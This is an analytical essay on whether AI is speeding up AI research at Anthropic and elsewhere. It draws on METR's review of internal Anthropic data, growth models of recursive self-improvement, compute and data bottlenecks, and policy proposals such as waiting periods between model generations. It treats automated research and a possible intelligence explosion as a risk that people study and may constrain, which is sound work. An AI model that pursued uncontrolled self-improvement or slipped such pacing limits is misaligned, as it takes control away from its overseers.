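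Anthropic gave METR access to data that no outsider had seen before. The data included test scores for unreleased models, the compute used in different kinds of training, past estimates of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and the amount spent on running AI agents. METR could also see how Anthropic credited progress to particular people. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable.

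METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted one trend to models from before October 2025 and another to later ones, and found that the later scores rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The answer depends a good deal on which models and methods go into the calculation:

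| Calculation | Later growth compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's estimate for the release of Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to standard tests than those of its competitors.

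Between February and April 2026, the AECI score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 8 points, a gain that used to take six months. At that time, the estimated change in growth rate depended heavily on where the new trend was assumed to start. Growth was 1.9 times as fast as before if it started at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it started at Opus 4.6, the next model. Three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, help to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi points out that their scores don't fit a single jump with Mythos, but accepts that the released models alone could be read that way.

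Based on all the evidence it saw, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff still disagree. Many had not expected a clear acceleration, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends so heavily on compute. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also predicted a smaller speedup for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

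The finding matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration.

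### Was AI the cause?

METR's best guess is that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI's help. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the change of pace at Anthropic, because training compute kept growing at no more than its earlier rate. Something else must have changed. It could be AI's help with research, but it could also be more staff or more compute for experiments, since METR's finding covers only training compute. This episode is more informative about people and compute than the years before 2024, when both grew together.

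The staff polls help a little in interpreting the result. If people really were 12 times as productive and the pace only doubled, most of their extra work made little difference, and something other than their time was the main limit. If they were two or three times as productive, the extra work made much more difference. The lower figure seems likelier because people estimate their own speedups badly, but it rests on the same kind of guesswork.

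In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different cause, that Anthropic began to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The acceleration of 2024, which many people attribute to reasoning models, appears in OpenAI's scores but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's scores accelerated only in late 2025, by about the same factor of two. Nostalgebraist also notes that the best score across all companies did not speed up twice. If AI agents were doubling the pace of research, OpenAI should have sped up again, since it uses them too.

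This objection is strong, and METR's own view of late 2025 is consistent with it. Anthropic could have moved compute from raw-text training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total faster, so the finding on compute does not refute the objection. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, well before its scores began rising faster, so the delay needs explaining. The comparison with OpenAI is also uneven, since METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models and nobody outside OpenAI has the equivalent scores for its models.

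Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. From the roughly 100 pages METR submitted, Anthropic cut material that included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help competitors and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. Researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

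METR thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal progress look like an acceleration. In Anthropic's April figures, growth was 15.5 points a year in the earlier period and 28.8 in the later one. If the company's normal rate was 20 points a year, the later growth would be a speedup of only 1.4 times.

The index also consists mostly of tasks whose results are easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that real work is much messier than the tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's time horizons implied. Anthropic has not published comparable data. However, METR saw signs that AECI had sometimes understated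 growth in models' practical abilities.

If Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI's training methods, its scores in 2027 should continue along the new, steeper line or fall back towards the old one. If AI's help with research is the main cause of the faster growth, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve. METR reports that some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen further, which favours the second explanation, but it could not publish the details.

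## What would limit progress if people no longer did the research

AI systems at Anthropic still mostly assist people, and no company has handed all of its research over to AI. Forecasts of what would follow such a handover combine economists' models of growth with numbers from AI's recent past. Most start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### The growth model

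Applied to AI research, the equation reads:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency improves. λ is at most 1, because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling their number makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

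growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, efficiency (A) grows more slowly as it rises. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% longer than the one before. Companies have so far kept growth going by hiring more researchers.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If a new method halves the compute that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, writes this as L = C × A in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where C is compute. With C fixed, L is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

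| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r = λ/β | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | About 16% less time | About 19% more time |
| Ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |

Economists call the ratio r the returns to research. Even if AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating on its own only if r is above 1.

Taken literally, the first column reaches infinite efficiency after 6.3 years, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. Nobody working on these models seems to expect that. The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect at once, but training a leading model takes about three months. In this example, the ninth doubling would take only three months. Forethought proves that if each trip around the loop takes some minimum time, growth can't become infinite by any date, however large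 the improvements. Growth could still keep speeding up, because each new model could be a bigger advance than the last. Companies might also shorten the loop by training an existing model further instead of starting a new one.

### Estimates of r

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the input. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

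Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision work that produced the shortcut connections used in transformers. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Efficiency in the field grew about 3-fold a year, OpenAI's compute 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up about two-thirds of research spending. Using continuous growth rates, r is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96.

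This figure could be too low, since OpenAI also draws on university research, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly. Including universities would reduce the measured growth in input and so raise r. Tadepalli gets 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, from efficiency estimates that give most weight to the compute needed to run a model. Compute per running model is the better measure here because it determines how many AI researchers a set of chips can support. But the historical data are too uncertain to show whether growth would accelerate, since the central estimates fall on both sides of 1 and the ranges are wide.

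The equation also treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model has two conditions, that AI takes over more research tasks and that each unit of compute yields more research. The first looks easier to meet. Based on METR's time horizons and task lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

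Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That isn't a 49% probability, because the simulations cover only the range of published estimates, and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth.

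### Adding compute for experiments

AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as chips to run on. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. A common formula for combined research effort is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute and L is labour, and the two halves give them equal weight. We start with one unit of each, so F is 1, and we then add labour without adding compute.

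| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | Unlimited |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the two inputs are perfect substitutes, better planning can fully make up for a lack of experiments. At an elasticity of zero, every experiment takes a fixed amount of both inputs, so extra researchers add nothing. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, much as Amdahl's law does for a single project, and the height of the ceiling depends heavily on the exact value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the elasticity in the third row and calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same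 supply would only double research effort.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when growth accelerates if both kinds of compute stay fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort has to exceed 1. If it is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as efficiency rises. They consider this fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

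In the middle case, where labour's share is a third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, r has to be above 3, and none of their central estimates is close to that. In the first worked example, with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the growth rate would depend on A^(0.25−0.5) instead of A^(0.75−0.5). Each doubling would then take about 19% longer than the last, instead of 16% less time.

Better algorithms could raise this ceiling by letting each experiment use less compute, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them each year and both inputs would grow. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If every experiment has to approach the scale of the largest training run, a more efficient algorithm doesn't increase the number of experiments, because the company will also use it to train a more capable model on the same chips.

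### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute can replace labour, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee, and they did. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in research compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58.

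Their second model counts experiments instead of calculations, and assumes that a useful experiment must grow with the company's main training run. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero.

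Compute's growing share of the companies' spending supports both results, depending on whether its price is measured per calculation or per full-size experiment. Calculations got cheaper, and companies that spend a larger share of their budget on something after its price falls are probably using it in place of something else. But full-size experiments got more expensive, and if companies spend a larger share on something despite a higher price, they probably can't do without it.

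The data are too poor to choose between the two models. There are only 27 data points, one for each company and year. The companies did not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which they admit could badly distort the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which about 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first result is also fragile, because when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, the elasticity came out at 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line.

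The extent to which small experiments can replace large ones is probably a better guide. Karpathy's agent and the *TasteVal* results suggest that better researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, but small tests would have missed most of the Transformer's advantage. An elasticity of zero therefore looks too pessimistic, while 2.58 probably overstates how well labour can replace the largest experiments.

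### Is the loop already strong enough?

The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether progress would already sustain its own acceleration with people still involved. Their test multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × gain in research productivity per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. The first is taken to be 1, because efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. The third comes from Epoch AI's data, in which the score rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The second number, the gain per point, then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

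Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. A 15% gain in research productivity per point compounds to roughly a doubling over 4.5 points, so each doubling of efficiency has to at least double research productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per point starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would make research only about one and a half times as productive. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain over that period was probably smaller. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers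 far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The gain can be below the threshold even if r is above 1. In the growth model, research is fully automated, so doubling efficiency doubles the supply of researchers. In 2026 people still had to set a better AI model's tasks and check its work, and much of the possible gain was lost waiting for them. As AI takes over more of the setting and checking, the gain per point should rise towards its level under full automation, unless compute limits it.

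The threshold also depends on r, the returns to research. If r were 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would be a gain of about 8% per point, and 9% would exceed it. But if Claude had made staff only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, too little for any r between 1.2 and 1.9.

This calculation predates METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which undermines one of the inputs. The returns to research were set at 1 on the assumption that progress was steady, but METR thinks Anthropic's pace has probably doubled. The inputs were also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

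METR did not publish a new figure for the gain per point. The Anthropic staff polls could provide one, since reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model. If the internal model scored 5 points higher, the gain would be 15% a point, which is at the threshold. If it scored 10 points higher, the gain would be 7%. METR gave those polls little weight. Its other findings make it more likely that the loop has strengthened since the 9% estimate, but they don't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing.

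### The case for rapid growth

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, sets out the argument for a fast acceleration. They estimate that AI's efficiency doubles about every six months in both training and running models. Research effort has probably grown more slowly than that, which implies that r is above 1. Automation would also suddenly increase the number of researchers. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) says that a few hundred people work on software research at each leading company, and that AI could replace them with the equivalent of millions. Its estimates of the initial speedup range from 2-fold to 20-fold, and it calls them very speculative.

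Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute and long training runs would slow progress. But they expect better algorithms to speed up both experiments and training runs, as they have in the past. If so, the first systems able to automate all of AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, doubted that automating research alone would achieve so much. If researchers and experiments depend on each other, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. They knew of no good estimate of how strong this dependence is, but noted that it is common elsewhere in the economy. They expected most of AI's effect on growth to come from automating ordinary jobs. Cunningham and colleagues model a wider loop, in which better AI raises revenue, which pays for chips and data. This loop could sustain an acceleration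 even when the research loop alone is too weak, though it would work more slowly because companies have to build the chips and data centres.

The two sides agree on most of the mechanism but differ on the elasticity and on how far experiments can shrink. Eth and Davidson's conclusion is plausible if small experiments remain informative, but the historical record can't establish it because compute was growing too.

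### The case for diminishing returns

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to conclude that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 9% estimate implies a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Most of the difference could come from assumptions about how much AI was already helping. With the other numbers unchanged, a 5- to 10-fold shortfall means that AI had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, which is close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 and easier to believe than a fourfold increase.

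Naam adds that maintaining the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's later finding counts against that, but only for one company. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that an agent can lower a single measure, such as the loss on a test set, but training a leading model requires improving many things at once without making others worse. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, and in the later stages of training over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Lambert therefore expects extra agents and compute to bring more and more repetition, and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

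Whether a line looks straight depends on the scale, though, and the ECI already rises in a roughly straight line when compute grows exponentially. Lambert was also writing in March 2026, before Anthropic's models took on longer projects. The underlying objection still holds, since most of the impressive results so far come from problems where a single score measures success.

An acceleration could also begin and then stop. If a program already runs at half the maximum speed of its chips, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe another cause. Training may depend on two processes, and if AI can improve only one, the other limits the total speedup, as in Amdahl's law. They expect such temporary accelerations because AI is better at improvements that are easy to check, such as faster code, than at new architectures.

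Forecasters have been cautious about a large acceleration. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible because such a system might not make progress three times as fast.

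### Chips for bigger models

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their value. In an essay mainly about data, Forethought considers a case where algorithms improve only half as fast without growth in training compute. This would halve r, lowering Ho and Whitfill's range to between 0.6 and 0.95. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly prevent a software-only acceleration.

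The problem may be smaller than the history suggests. Companies kept making their training runs larger, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If the number of chips were fixed, they would look for different methods. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

In practice, compute would keep growing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that better hardware has recently increased compute 1.5-fold a year and higher spending 2.5-fold. Together with a 3-fold annual gain from algorithms, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. AI could help design better chips, but putting a new design into production takes months and building a factory takes years.

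Money, electricity or public support could run short first. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. If companies had automated their research, a cancelled data centre would slow their progress more than it does now, because chips would be scarcer than research labour.

### Data without human experts

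Chan and colleagues warn that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

Forethought replies that a software acceleration doesn't need ever more data. Algorithmic progress largely means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a harder problem, because developers have relied on human writing and experts for good data. Once AI is better than those experts, it has to produce better data than already exists, for example by working on a problem for a long time and training the next model on the result.

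An AI researcher could be worse at using its own discoveries than methods it learned from people. Today's models can work with the Transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and implementations of it. A newly invented method would have none of these, and current models learn poorly from a few examples. AI could write the missing material, but that takes compute, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text.

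Forethought argues that these problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three doublings of efficiency would have taken 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, and the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer. They then take 18, 15.1 and 12.7 months, each still shorter than the one before.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the handicap stays constant. If good data became harder to make at each new level of ability, this would act like a higher β, and r could fall below 1. Existing estimates of r may also be too high for this purpose, because they may include gains from better text, and developers can pick out the best human writing only once. Forethought concedes that forecasts based on past trends would then be too aggressive, but adds that developers are already close to the limit of human quality in many areas, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the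 effect is probably small.

Data seems to limit AI research less than it limits most other work, because an AI system can test a change to a training program within hours. Forethought expects automated researchers to help AI catch up in other fields by inventing a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. It cites AlphaZero as an example of an algorithm that works across tasks, but most jobs don't offer the unlimited practice and exact score that a game does.

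### Limits that people choose

People could decide to slow AI research even if chips and data were plentiful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, but his plan would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let governments block risky training.

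Such a wait would set a minimum time for each trip around the loop, and adding chips or AI researchers would not shorten the wait. If training takes three months and the wait follows it, a company could complete only about two trips a year. That would slow progress only a little while each generation takes most of a year anyway, but it would matter far more if AI could otherwise build its successor in weeks.

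A wait limits how often a much stronger model joins the research, but not how much stronger each one is. By Forethought's argument, growth could still speed up if each generation were a larger advance than the last. Preventing that would require a rule about the models themselves, such as a monthly cap on capability gains or a requirement that people approve each large training run. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing a series of models, each only slightly stronger than the one before.

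Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to constrain an acceleration, because normal policymaking would be too slow once it began. A company that waited alone would fall behind its rivals. If efficiency were doubling every three months, a rival that skipped a single 90-day wait would gain a twofold lead.
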